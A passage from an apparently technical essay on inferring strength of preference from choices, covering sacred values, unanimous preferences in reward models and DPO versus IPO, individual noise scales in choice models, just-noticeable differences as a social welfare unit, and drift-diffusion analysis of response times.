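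The wording of a question can affect whether people with protected values consider the amount of harm. When researchers asked them whether it is *less* wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, only 38% of the answers reflected the amount of harm. When the question was whether it is *worse* for it to happen twice, 84% did. In another study, people with protected values were more willing than others to make trade-offs when they saw a series of different amounts of harm, but Iliev and colleagues report a failed attempt to replicate this.

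Most of these experiments used hypothetical questions. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Iliev and colleagues warn against dismissing such values as posturing, and mention soldiers who throw themselves on grenades to save their friends. Both points are reasons not to infer a number directly from a refusal. Treating every refusal as a sign of infinite value would exaggerate many preferences. It would also let one person determine a public decision, since, as Baron and Leshner observe, a single infinite value makes the average infinite. But a finite value obtained after reframing may depend on which framing the researcher chose.

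### Overfitting to unanimous choices

Infinite differences can also disrupt the training of language models. If *r* is the reward, π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving response *y*, and *τ* is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from that model, the best trained model satisfies

π(*y*)/π(*y*′) = [π₀(*y*)/π₀(*y*′)] × exp([*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)]/*τ*)

If the difference in reward is finite, a stronger penalty keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. But if annotators always prefer *y* to *y*′, the Bradley–Terry difference is infinite, and the trained model never produces *y*′, however strong the penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that small samples make this problem worse. If 80% of people prefer *y*, three annotators will all choose it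 about half the time, and the result from a single annotator is always unanimous.

In theory, this affects both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that skips the reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers restrain the reward model during training, so it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best. This imperfect fit keeps the language model close to its starting point. The largest differences between a reward model's scores therefore partly reflect how its developers restrained it.

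Their own method, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the choice probability, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and annotators always prefer the first. DPO then trains the model to give only the first, whatever the penalty. With IPO, the model gives it 62% of the time when *τ* is 1 and 99.3% when *τ* is 0.1. In a small simulation with three responses and one comparison of each pair, the model trained with DPO gave only the winning response at every penalty strength tested, whereas the model trained with IPO stayed closer to the starting model when the penalty was strong.

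IPO limits the effects of unanimity but does not measure strength of preference. A 100% preference counts twice as much as a 75% one, and the spelling slip still counts as much as the medical error. The limit is also incomplete, because if the data compare only two of three possible responses, IPO fixes the ratio between those two responses' probabilities but does not constrain the third's. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the trained model can then move arbitrarily far from the starting model.

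Predictions about other pairs also become unstable when some preferences are near-certain. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which people choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula places A and B 4.6 and 3.9 units above C, so its prediction for A against B depends on a small difference between two large and poorly measured numbers. If two trained models both learn 2% for C over B, but one learns 99.99% for A over C and the other 98.01%, the first predicts that people will choose A over B 99.5% of the time and the second predicts 50%, even though the models differ by only two percentage points on A over C. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 96% for the first, but their formula yields 99.5%.) They prove that every smooth, symmetric link function that approaches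 0 and 1 has the same weakness.

To see whether real language models behave this way, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, and included no examples comparing the first with the third. Small changes in the training data sometimes moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 100%. Not all of these jumps happened where the theory predicts, so other features of training probably contributed.

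Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this instability or weaken the strongest preferences. They also recommend longer rankings, which make the predicted probabilities more stable. However, longer rankings don't show how large the strongest utility differences are.

### Questions that avoid saturation

A better approach is to ask questions that people answer inconsistently, for example by inserting intermediate options. A utility difference of 7 produces a reversal about once in 1,100 choices, so an experimenter who asks the question 700 times will more likely than not see no reversals. If she can find six intermediate options, each one unit from the next, people will choose the better of two neighboring options 73% of the time. With 100 answers for each of the seven steps, the sum of the estimated differences has a standard error of about 0.6.

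Adding up the steps along a chain of intermediate options works only if the noise is the same for every pair. It also fails when the options differ in just one obvious way. If responses differ only in having zero, one, two or three spelling errors, people will pick the one with fewer errors every time. The experimenter has to give the worse response some advantage, such as an extra useful detail, and increase it until people's choices are split. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

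Response times may add information when choices are unanimous, but a quick refusal can come from a rule as well as from a strong preference. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner propose that sacred values can make decisions easier because people have already ruled out the trade-off.

Another way is to make the worse outcome unlikely. An annotator could choose between a system that makes a spelling slip in every answer and one that spells perfectly but gives dangerous medical advice once in *n* answers. If she is indifferent when *n* is 10,000, and weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the dangerous advice is 10,000 times as bad as the slip. Baron and Leshner suggest that trade-offs could be measured this way because people are more flexible about small risks. If she rejects the second system at every *n* tested, her preference may be lexical or sacred, but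 no finite series of questions can rule out that she would accept it at a larger *n*.

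## The noise scale of each person

Better questions can keep Ana from giving the same answer every time, but her answers still measure her preferences only relative to her own noise. The *noise scale* is the size of the random part of a person's utility. It differs between people, and we can't tell by how much from choices alone.

### The same choices from different preferences

Let *u* be a person's utility, *b* her noise scale and *F* the link function. Then

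P(A over B) = *F*([*u*(A) − *u*(B)] / *b*)

If we multiply all of a person's utilities and her noise scale by the same positive number, every choice probability stays the same, so her choices determine only the ratio of a utility difference to her noise scale. The table shows four people whose true utilities we suppose are known in a common unit. The percentages follow from the logistic curve.

| | Utility difference between A and B | Noise scale | Ratio | Chooses A |
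|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| Emma | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Finn | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 58% |

Carla and Dan make the same choices, although A matters three times as much to Dan. Asking them about more options doesn't reveal this difference. If all of Dan's utility differences are three times Carla's, and so is his noise, their choice percentages are the same for every pair.

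Emma and Dan care equally about A, but Emma looks three times as passionate because she is careful or has practice with such decisions. Finn cares as much as Carla, but he looks nearly indifferent because he is tired or confused. One person's noise can also change within a day, resembling Carla's in the morning and Finn's at night.

These errors can change a group's decision. Ana's utilities for the park, the library and the pool were 6, 4 and 1, and Ben's were 1, 4 and 5, so the library had the highest total. Suppose those numbers share a unit, but Ben's noise scale is 2 and Ana's is 1. An analyst who assumes equal noise will halve Ben's utilities to 0.5, 2 and 2.5. The park then beats the library by 6.5 to 6, because Ana's choices are more consistent than Ben's. If Ana's noise scale were 4 and Ben's 1, the pool would win.

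Comparisons within one person are still valid if her noise scale is constant, because dividing one utility difference by another cancels the scale. Transport economists rely on this when they estimate the value of travel time, which is the utility of a minute saved divided by the utility of a unit of money.

### Comparing two groups

Much of the research on this problem uses *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose between options that differ in attributes such as price or travel time. For each attribute, analysts estimate a coefficient equal to the utility of one more unit divided by the noise scale. They usually work with the inverse of the noise scale, the *scale factor*, which is higher for people who choose more consistently.

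If two groups differ only in how noisy their choices are, all their coefficients differ by the same proportion. Suppose one group's coefficients are −0.04 for a minute of travel and −0.08 for a dollar, and another's are −0.02 and −0.04. Both groups would pay 50 cents to save a minute, and the second might just be twice as noisy. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed what became the standard test. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model in which the groups have the same coefficients but may have different scale factors. If the joint model fits almost as well, the analyst concludes that the groups share preferences. A further test shows whether their scale factors differ.

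Passing the test shows only that the two groups' coefficients are proportional. The second group may be twice as noisy, or its members may care half as much about both time and money. An analyst needs to know which is true to measure strength of preference, but not to forecast traffic or estimate the value of a minute.

*Taste or Scale?* (2026), in *Medical Decision Making*, warns that groups can appear to value health outcomes differently when they really differ in how consistently they decide. If caregivers' coefficients were half the size of patients', for example, the caregivers might care less about every outcome, or they might just answer less consistently.

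Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show how misleading the test can be. Their first case is a survey of 318 people about projects to protect shorebirds, intended to offset ecological damage elsewhere. They separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. When the scale factors were held equal, the test firmly rejected the hypothesis that these 68 shared the other 250 people's preferences. It no longer rejected that hypothesis once the scale factors could differ (p = 0.08). The model had given the group of 68 a scale factor of about 0.00000002, so small that any preferences would have almost no effect on the choices it predicted.

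Few analysts would believe a number like that, so the second case is more worrying. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four attributes. The table shows the true values they used.

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 8 |

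Group B was 1.8 times as noisy as group A, and its members cared half as much about two of the attributes and not at all about the other two. The test did not detect the difference in preferences (p = 0.9995), and the estimated scale factor for group B was 0.32 relative to group A. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the groups wanted the same things and that group B was about three times as noisy, because the estimated scale factor combined the difference in noise with a real difference in strength of preference.

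Noise also depends on the question. In another of their cases, 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile saw lists of four reasons for not monitoring the coastal areas their organizations manage. They picked the most and the least important reason on each list. Both kinds of answer fitted a single set of preferences, but the noise was 2.7 times as large when people picked the least important reason.

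Davis and colleagues then looked for hidden groups among the same fishers. Their model put 25% in a consistent group and 75% in a much noisier one. When they expressed the coefficients in units based on the consistent group's choices of the most important reason, three reasons differed significantly from the baseline reason. In the noisier group's units, only one did, although the model and its fit were the same. They recommend reporting the coefficients in every group's units, because a reader who sees only the consistent group's might think that everyone had clear preferences.

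### Can noise be separated from taste?

Two groups are the simple case. In practice each person has her own tastes and her own noise, and the usual model for this is *mixed logit*, in which the coefficients vary randomly across people. Louviere and others suspected that much of this variation was really variation in noise. In 2010 Denzil Fiebig, Michael Keane, Louviere and Nada Wasi developed the *generalized multinomial logit* to separate the two. A person's coefficient for an attribute is

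*θ* = *αμ* + [*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*α*]*ση*

Here *μ* is the average coefficient, *ση* is the person's departure from it, and *α* is her scale factor, which averages 1 across people. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scale factor also applies to her departure from the average. When *γ* is 0, the formula becomes *α*(*μ* + *ση*), which is her tastes multiplied by her scale factor. Such models often fit better than a standard mixed logit, and some researchers took this as proof that people differ in noise.

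Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two can't be separated, because only the product of a person's scale factor and her tastes affects her choices. If people differ in noise, those with little noise will have large coefficients for both time and cost, so the two coefficients will be correlated across people. But they may also be correlated because people who hate delays also tend to hate spending money. A mixed logit with correlated coefficients allows for both explanations but can't distinguish between them.

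The argument is easiest to follow with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Let *β* be a person's taste for an attribute, so that her coefficient is *θ* = *αβ*, and let her scale factor be independent of her tastes. Then

- variance of ln *θ*(time) = variance of ln *α* + variance of ln *β*(time)
- variance of ln *θ*(cost) = variance of ln *α* + variance of ln *β*(cost)
- covariance of ln *θ*(time) and ln *θ*(cost) = variance of ln *α* + covariance of ln *β*(time) and ln *β*(cost)

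If all these quantities are normally distributed, an analyst can estimate only the averages and the three numbers on the left from the choices, but there are four unknowns on the right. The analyst can solve for the variation in noise by assuming that tastes for time and cost are uncorrelated, but a different assumption gives a different answer.

Hess and Rose demonstrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. The table compares three models. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit.

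| Separate scale factor | Tastes for time and cost | Variation in the scale factor (standard deviation of its logarithm) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | May be correlated | None | −9,326.7 |
| Yes | Uncorrelated | 1.86 | −9,326.5 |
| Yes | May be correlated | 0.12, not significantly different from 0 | −9,323.9 |

In the second model, people differ greatly in noise: someone one standard deviation above the middle has a scale factor 6.4 times the typical one. In the third model, people hardly differ in noise. Yet the three models fit about equally well, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error.

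They also explain why a separate scale factor seemed to improve the fit in earlier work. Those studies assumed that tastes were normally distributed. Multiplying such tastes by a varying scale factor gives their distribution a more flexible shape, which may fit better whether or not people differ in noise. In the Danish data, adding a scale factor to normally distributed tastes raised the log-likelihood by 307 points, but the first model in the table fits better still, with no separate scale factor and one parameter fewer. Fiebig and colleagues conceded that one could read their model as a more flexible distribution, and Hess and Rose hold that this is the only correct reading.

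Even if taste had been successfully separated from scale, this would not have measured strength of preference, because "taste" in these models mainly means the relative importance of attributes. If someone came to care twice as much about everything, her relative tastes would stay the same and her scale factor would double, exactly as if her noise had halved.

### Four assumptions that would settle it

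Analysts who want to compare strength of preference between people have to add an assumption, most commonly that everyone has the same noise scale. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model sets this scale to 1 for all annotators, so a 73% choice probability implies the same strength of preference for every annotator.

The experimenter can remove the effect of noise by measuring preferences in money. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.05 units of utility to both Carla and Dan. If the experimenter varies the prices of A and B, she will find that Carla would pay $20 more for A than for B, and Dan $60 more. Noise makes Dan less sensitive to price and to everything else in the same proportion, so it cancels out. The comparison between Carla and Dan is correct only because a dollar is worth the same to both of them. If Dan were poorer and a dollar were worth 0.15 units to him, he would also pay just $20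 more, and the difference between them would disappear again.

Economists sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar gained or lost by a poor person. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) describes such weights as reflecting differences in how much income affects people's well-being. But to choose the weights, economists must already have compared well-being between people, which measuring in money was supposed to make possible.

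A third approach measures noise separately, with questions that have right answers. Suppose Carla and Dan judge which room is larger in the same pairs, and Carla is right 73% of the time and Dan 58%. Their log-odds are 1 and 0.33, so Dan is three times as noisy, and multiplying his inferred utility differences by three makes them comparable with Carla's. This assumes that people who are noisy about rooms are equally noisy about parks and libraries. That may not hold, because the Chilean fishers' noise nearly tripled when the question changed from the most important reason to the least important. Someone may also be good at judging rooms only because she is an architect. Hess and Rose see promise in a related method, which estimates the scale factor partly from other data, such as how engaged people were with the survey.

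The last approach predicts each person's noise from observed traits such as age or education. Hess and Rose exempt it from their main criticism because it doesn't try to separate two kinds of random variation, but they warn that it can attribute differences in taste to noise. It works only if the traits affect noise and not strength of preference. If retired people choose between bus routes more consistently than others, they may be paying more attention, or they may depend more on the bus.

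### Noise scales in reward models

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies this last approach to reward models. It models the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to another as the difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's scale factor. The rewards are the same for everyone, but the scale factor depends on traits such as age, religion and familiarity with language models. The scale factor can be negative for annotators who tend to choose the worse response.

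They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 annotators come from 75 countries. PRISM's annotators had scored each response, but the model used only which of two responses scored higher. Some of the estimated effects on the scale factor, each relative to a baseline group, were:

| Trait | Effect on the scale factor |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.28 |
| Aged 35–44 | +0.19 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.20 |
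| Fluent in English | +0.01 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.08 |

All of these were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues call the scale factor "rationality", so in their terms older annotators are more rational.

These estimates depend on two assumptions. First, doubling every scale factor and halving every difference in reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so Liu and colleagues set the unit by fixing the coefficient of one trait at 1. Second, they assume that all annotators share the same rewards. Without this assumption, the higher scale factor of older annotators could just as well mean that they care more about the quality of answers, or that the shared rewards are closer to their tastes, since people with unusual tastes look noisy when a model assumes that everyone has the same tastes. The estimates therefore can't show how strength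 of preference differs between people, because the model assumes that it doesn't. Personalized reward models remove this assumption by giving each annotator a separate reward function, but then an annotator's scale factor can't be separated from the strength of their preferences.

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) lets both rewards and noise vary between groups of judgments rather than between people. The judgments in each group reflect the same value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The model learns rewards and a *temperature* for each group, and the temperature serves as the noise scale. The log-odds of a choice are the difference in reward divided by the temperature.

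Doubling all the rewards and temperatures would not change any prediction, and nothing in the training objective fixes the temperatures' unit, because it penalizes only the size of the vectors that represent the groups. If the network is flexible enough, it can also double one group's rewards and temperature without affecting the others. A high temperature might therefore reflect noisy judgments or a wide spread of reward scores.

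This ambiguity does not stop the model from serving its purpose, which is to predict choices with the right degree of confidence in every group. On Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons, it picked the preferred response 64% of the time, against 61% to 63% for the alternatives. Its predicted probabilities also matched the observed frequencies well on average. But those probabilities depend only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so their accuracy is not evidence that the model has separated reward from temperature correctly.

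### Noise as the common unit

Some economists regard a person's noise as the right unit for comparing her with others. Psychologists define a *just-noticeable difference* as the smallest change that a person detects reliably, where "reliably" usually means 75% of the time. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed putting utilitarianism into practice by counting each just-noticeable increase in pleasure equally for everyone.

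In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice probability of 75% corresponds to log-odds of 1.1, so a just-noticeable difference is 1.1 times the noise scale. Counting these differences therefore means dividing by the noise scale. A is 0.9 just-noticeable differences better than B for both Carla and Dan, 2.7 for Emma and 0.3 for Finn. On this view, the numbers are correct as they stand, so Carla's and Dan's preferences are equally strong, and Emma's is nine times as strong as Finn's.

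Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give the proposal a modern foundation. They start from Luce's example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain, so a person is indifferent between cups with *n* and *n* + 1 grains for every *n*. If indifference were transitive, she would be indifferent between any two amounts of sugar. Luce proposed that a person prefers *x* to *y* only when *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) exceeds a threshold *δ*. The number of whole thresholds that fit between two options is then the same in every utility function that represents her preferences with that threshold.

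Argenziano and Gilboa then add one condition, *Consistency*. If only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when she can't tell the difference. Suppose Ana's goods improve step by step while everyone else's stay the same. Society must notice each improvement exactly when Ana does, so each of her noticeable steps must be worth one of society's. The same is true of Ben, whatever Ana has at the time. Social welfare must therefore be the sum of everyone's utility divided by their threshold:

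*W* = *u*₁/*δ*₁ + *u*₂/*δ*₂ + … + *uₙ*/*δₙ*

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived the same sum in 1975 from a different condition, that society should prefer *x* to *y* if at least half of its members do and nobody prefers *y*. Ng calls the result unweighted utilitarianism and Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted, but Ng explains that the names differ only because he sets everyone's threshold to 1 in advance.

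The comparison's main attraction is that it requires only people's choices. It also agrees with some common moral judgments. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled person notices every extra 100 meters between a parking space and a building, while others may not. Similarly, $100 probably makes fewer noticeable differences to a rich person than to a poor one.

Consistency is less plausible when people care about one another's goods, or about things they share. Ng notes that if Ana's new car pollutes Ben's street, society shouldn't consider only Ana's preferences. Holding other people's *utilities* fixed instead of their goods repairs the condition, but Ng adds that consumer choices alone are then no longer enough. That limits the method for public projects like the park and the library, which affect everyone.

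A harder problem is that dividing each person's utility by her threshold gives more weight to people who make finer distinctions. Suppose one tenant notices a change of 0.2°C and her neighbor notices only a change of 1°C. If both apartments are five degrees too cold, the first tenant is 25 steps from comfort and the neighbor only five. Her discomfort would count five times as much, even if both are equally miserable. A person's weight can also change over time. A wine taster who learns to tell similar bottles apart gets more weight on wine, and a person whose medication makes her inattentive gets less weight on everything. Defenders could reply that finer perception brings more intense experience. That may be true of some people, but we can't confirm it from choice percentages, because greater intensity and lower noise have the same effect on choices.

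The unit may not be stable for one person either. In Tversky and Russo's experiment, the same difference in area was easier to see between rectangles of similar shape, so the number of just-noticeable differences in it depended on the shapes being compared. People also make finer distinctions when they take more time to gather evidence before choosing, so under the proposal they could give their preferences more weight by slowing down. Anyone who adopts the proposal therefore has to decide which task and conditions should set each person's unit.

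## How response times carry information about strength of preference

Choices show the size of a utility difference only relative to the noise, and if someone always chooses the same option, they don't show even that. Response times are a second measurement of the same decisions. People tend to take longer over close choices, a pattern called the *chronometric* regularity. If this tendency is reliable enough, an analyst can infer a strong preference from a quick answer.

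### Close choices take longer

In *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked 712 people across three studies to make 27 choices each between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. One question offered $54 that day or $55 in 117 days. Each person had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they chose in one randomly selected question. From the choices, they estimated how steeply each group discounted delayed money. In one study, $55 in 117 days was worth an estimated $32 or so immediately, so that question was easy. The closeness of the two options' estimated values explained 54% of the variation in average response time between questions, and 70% when the discount rate could vary with the size of the reward.

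Chabris and colleagues also estimated the discount rates from response times alone. The daily rates in the three studies were 1.12%, 0.43% and 0.51%, compared with 0.94%, 0.60% and 0.50% from choices. These are group averages, and individual times vary much more. One person spent 59 seconds on a question in a study where the mean was 3.4 seconds. The researchers don't recommend estimating discount rates from response times in practice, but they take the agreement as evidence that response times and preferences are connected.

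Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, looked for the same pattern within individuals. In their data, 100 people accepted or declined gambles, 41 chose between money now and money later, and 30 divided money between themselves and a stranger. Konovalov and Krajbich used each person's choices to work out which questions left that person close to indifferent. In every data set, people were slowest on those questions.

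In two of the experiments, people answered every question twice. With gambles, they took a median of 2.36 seconds the first time on choices they later reversed, and 1.40 seconds on choices they later repeated. With delayed payments, the figures were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. Slower choices were still more likely to be reversed after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated difference in value, perhaps because the same two options can seem closer in value on one occasion than on another.

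They also tried to recover preferences without using the choices. For each person, they took the slowest tenth of the answers, calculated the preferences that would make someone indifferent on each of those questions, and averaged the results. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with the estimates from choices, whereas the same method did not work on a random tenth of the answers. The slowest answers work best because long times occur almost only near indifference. Short times can occur at any strength of preference, so a single quick answer is weak evidence of a strong preference.

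Response times can show differences in strength of preference between people who make the same choice. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). Such comparisons can mislead if some people generally respond faster than others.

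### The drift-diffusion model

The most common explanation of the chronometric regularity is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. Suppose Ana is choosing between A and B. Her running total of evidence starts at 0. Each second it changes by *v*, the *drift*, plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. A positive drift favors A. She chooses A if the total reaches +*a* first and B if it reaches −*a* first. Her response time is the time the total takes to reach either threshold. The distance *a* represents her response caution, because a more cautious person waits for more evidence.

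The choice probability follows from a symmetry. Every path that ends at +*a* has a mirror image that ends at −*a* after the same time. A drift of *v* multiplies the likelihood of a path that ends at *z* after time *t* by exp(*vz* − *v*²*t*/2), compared with no drift. A path that ends at +*a* is therefore exp(2*av*) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes. So the odds of choosing A are exp(2*av*), and

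P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

This is the logistic curve again. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers often assume the drift is proportional to the utility difference. If it is, and Ana is equally cautious with every pair, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Her noise scale then depends partly on her caution, because greater caution (a larger *a*) makes her choices more consistent.

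The mean time takes one more step. The random movements average out to zero, so the total ends, on average, at the drift multiplied by the mean time. It also ends at +*a* with probability P and at −*a* otherwise, which gives an average of *a*(2P − 1). Setting the two equal and using 2P − 1 = tanh(*av*), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, gives

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

Now count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The mean of these signed choices is 2P − 1, so

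mean signed choice / mean time = *v*/*a*

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) base an estimation method on this ratio in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They prove that it remains *v*/*a*, the drift divided by the caution, even if the starting point varies randomly between decisions, provided it averages zero. The log-odds of the choices equal 2*av*. Multiplying half the log-odds by the ratio gives *v*², so choices and response times together determine both drift and caution, in units of the noise in the evidence.

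### When choices are nearly unanimous

The ratio is most useful when choice percentages approach 100%. The table shows what the model predicts for someone with a caution of 2.

| Drift | Chooses A | Mean signed choice | Mean time (seconds) | Ratio *v*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 0.46 | 3.70 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.76 | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
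| 4 | 99.99999% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

The drift quadruples between the third row and the last. The choice percentage rises by less than two points, while the mean time falls by about three quarters. Once someone always chooses A, the mean signed choice stays at 1, so the ratio is one divided by the mean time. As the preference gets stronger, the mean time keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising.

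Ana picked the park over the landfill 20 times out of 20, so her choices put no upper limit on the utility difference. Suppose she also picked the park over a parking lot 20 times out of 20, and that she took an average of 0.5 seconds with the landfill and 1 second with the parking lot. The model then implies that her preference for the park is twice as strong over the landfill as over the parking lot. With 20 answers each, the two mean times would have standard errors of about 8% and 11%.

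This precision depends on what the recorded times include besides deciding. If Ana needs half a second to read the question and press a button, her recorded times are 1 and 1.5 seconds, and the landfill preference looks only 1.5 times as strong. This *non-decision time* distorts estimates of the strongest preferences most, because it makes up the largest share of the shortest responses. The calculation also assumes that drift stays proportional to the utility difference at the extremes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed rule for turning utility differences into drifts, except that drift should favor the better option.

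Better predictions of choices are weak evidence that a model measures the largest differences in value correctly. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) found in two experiments that a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and response times predicted new choices better than a logistic model did. An earlier abstract of this research, *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, reports that the improvement was small when two items had very similar or very different values and substantial in between. The small improvement for very different values is expected, because such choices, like Ana's rejection of the landfill, are easy to predict even with a model that measures the difference incorrectly.

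Echenique and colleagues fitted their model to 100 of each person's choices between earlier and later payments and used it to predict 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times made the predictions more accurate. It also made people appear more patient than they did when preferences were estimated from choices alone.

### Testing the model

The ratio of mean signed choice to mean response time can be computed from any data, even if the person does not accumulate evidence as the drift-diffusion model describes. In *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, Fudenberg, Strack and colleagues (2020) work out what would show the model is wrong.

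Some models allow the boundaries to change during a decision. A person may require less evidence as time passes. If the total is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably close in value and further thought would help little. Slow choices would then be less consistent than quick ones, as in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments. With constant boundaries, the odds are the same at every response time, by the mirror-image argument. Falling boundaries also bias the simple ratio. People decide early when a preference is strong, while the boundary is still high, so dividing by the boundary makes strong preferences look weaker relative to mild ones.

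Fudenberg and colleagues show how to recover the drift anyway. At each response time, one multiplies the mean signed choice by the log-odds. One then averages the result over all responses, divides by twice the mean time and takes the square root. The boundary at any moment is the log-odds at that moment divided by twice the drift. They prove that data on a single pair fit some drift-diffusion model exactly when this drift and this boundary would produce the observed distribution of response times. (The theorem excludes pairs with zero drift.)

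For drift to equal a difference in utility across several pairs, the boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the drifts must add up. If the drift is 0.2 for park over library and 0.35 for library over pool, it must be 0.55 for park over pool. A researcher could therefore check a strong preference by comparing the drift for a lopsided pair with the sum of the drifts along a chain of intermediate options. This is hard to do with choices alone.

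Fudenberg and colleagues' statistical test uses the estimated drift and boundary to simulate response times, then compares these with the observed ones. They tried it only on artificial data. They first generated 1,000 responses at a time from a true drift-diffusion model, which the test should wrongly reject 5% of the time. The error rate was about 5% when the test assumed a constant boundary, but up to 11% when it allowed a flexible one. When they generated responses from a different process with the same choice percentage and mean time, the test with a constant boundary always detected the difference, but the most flexible version did so only 28% of the time. Even 1,000 answers to one question, far more than most experiments collect, may therefore be too few to test the more realistic versions of the model.

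### Inferring preferences without knowing the noise

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use response times without assuming a drift-diffusion model. They start from a random utility model and add one assumption: the larger the utility difference on a given occasion, in either direction, the faster the choice. They don't need to know the exact relationship. They prove three theorems, in each of which response times replace an assumption about noise.

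The first theorem allows the noise to have any shape. Let *p* be the probability that someone chooses *x* over *y*, Fₓ(*t*) the share of the choices of *x* that take at most *t* seconds, and F_y(*t*) the same share for *y*. If

F_y(*t*) ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × Fₓ(*t*) for every *t*

then *x* has at least as high a mean utility as *y*. If the inequality is strict for some *t*, *x* has a higher one. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives the rule that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani used to look for cycles: within every time limit, the person must choose *x* at least as often as *y*.

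The table applies the rule to 100 choices by Ana and 100 by the commuter who usually cycles but strongly prefers the bus on wet days. The counts, which are invented, show how many choices each person made within each time limit.

| Time limit | Ana: park | Ana: library | Commuter: cycling | Commuter: bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 seconds | 40 | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| 6 seconds | 60 | 24 | 50 | 30 |
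| None | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Ana has made 4 of her 30 library choices by two seconds, so the left side of the formula is 0.13. The right side is (70/30) × (15/70) = 0.50. The condition holds there and at the other limits, so if it also holds at all times in between, she prefers the park. For the commuter, the left side at two seconds is 20/30 = 0.67 and the right side is 0.17. The condition fails, so the rule doesn't imply that she prefers cycling. This is the correct result, because the bus is better for her on average.

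In the proof, choosing *x* within two seconds means that *x*'s advantage on that occasion exceeded some amount *s*, and choosing *y* within two seconds means that *y*'s advantage exceeded the same *s*. The condition therefore means that, for every *s*, *x* is at least as likely as *y* to be ahead by more than *s*. Adding up these probabilities over all values of *s* gives each option's average advantage, counted as zero when that option is behind, so *x*'s average must be at least as large as *y*'s.

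The rule is conservative, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, given the true distributions, it always finds the preferred option when the noise is symmetric, as in the usual normal and logistic models. The same is true if the data come from a drift-diffusion model with constant or falling boundaries.

The second theorem ranks utility differences, assuming that the noise is symmetric, though it may differ between pairs. A lower average response time doesn't establish that a pair has the larger utility difference, because greater noise also produces large momentary differences, and so quick choices. For example, suppose the better option is ahead by 2 on average in each of two pairs. In the first pair, the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to +5, so the person picks the better option 70% of the time, with a momentary advantage between 0 and 7. In the second pair, the noise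 is spread evenly from −50 to +50, so she picks the better option 52% of the time, with an advantage between 0 and 52. She is usually faster with the second pair, although the difference in mean utility is the same.

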